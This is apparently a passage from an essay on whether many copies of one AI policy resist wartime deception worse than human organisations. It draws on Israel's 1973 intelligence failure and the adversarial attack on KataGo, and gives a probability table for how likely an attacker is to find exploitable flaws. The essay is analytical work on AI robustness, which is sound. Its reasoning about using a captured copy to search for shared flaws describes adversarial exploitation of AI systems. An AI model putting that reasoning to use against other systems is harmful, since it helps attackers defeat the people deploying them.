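An organisation that ignores nearly all dissent loses its advantage over the copies. But a commander can't act on every warning, because some will be wrong, as the fears of war in May 1973 were. Hofi moved one brigade, which cost less than full mobilisation and prepared for the danger without assuming that war was certain.

A developer can try to create dissent among copies by giving them different evidence or telling one to argue against the rest. Different roles made the errors of Begin and colleagues' market traders less alike. Israel set up a similar "devil's advocate" department after the war. But a copy told to argue against the others still uses their shared policy to judge which objections are worth making. People face a milder form of this problem. Scholars in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum on international security, doubted that reorganisation alone would end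 intelligence failures.

### Whether greater capability would solve the problem

Although the comparison so far gives copies and people the same chance of seeing through a deception, a far more capable AI might do much better. The 1973 case partly supports this, because Israel had enough information to be suspicious and failed mainly in interpreting it. A better analyst might have noticed that Egypt no longer needed the air power on which the whole assumption depended. In some tests of current models, stronger ones also tend to resist lies and persuasive messages better than weaker ones.

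The attack on KataGo is evidence for the opposite view, although a general AI could question an enemy's motives, which a Go program can't do. The claim that such an AI would see through most human deception in war is conjecture, and so is the claim that it would keep a flaw its opponents could find and use.

Its opponents would need only one such flaw, but that does not make the number of flaws irrelevant. Suppose a policy has N exploitable flaws and an attacker has a probability f of finding each one in the time available. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one with probability

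1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Exploitable flaws | Attacker finds each with probability 1% | Attacker finds each with probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% |

Reducing the flaws from 100 to 10 helps a lot against the weaker attacker but only a little against the stronger one. Nobody knows the right values of N and f for a general AI. Greater capability might reduce N, while a captured copy and better search tools would raise f. A more capable AI might also notice the search, or keep its opponents from getting a copy to practise on.

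Human forces probably have many more flaws, but a trick that fools one officer will not always fool the next. An enemy can sometimes get around this by deceiving the person or office whose judgement everyone else has to follow. Egypt did not have to deceive Hofi, Luntz or Ya'ari, because Israel's leaders were relying on an estimate that left out the warnings these three had given.
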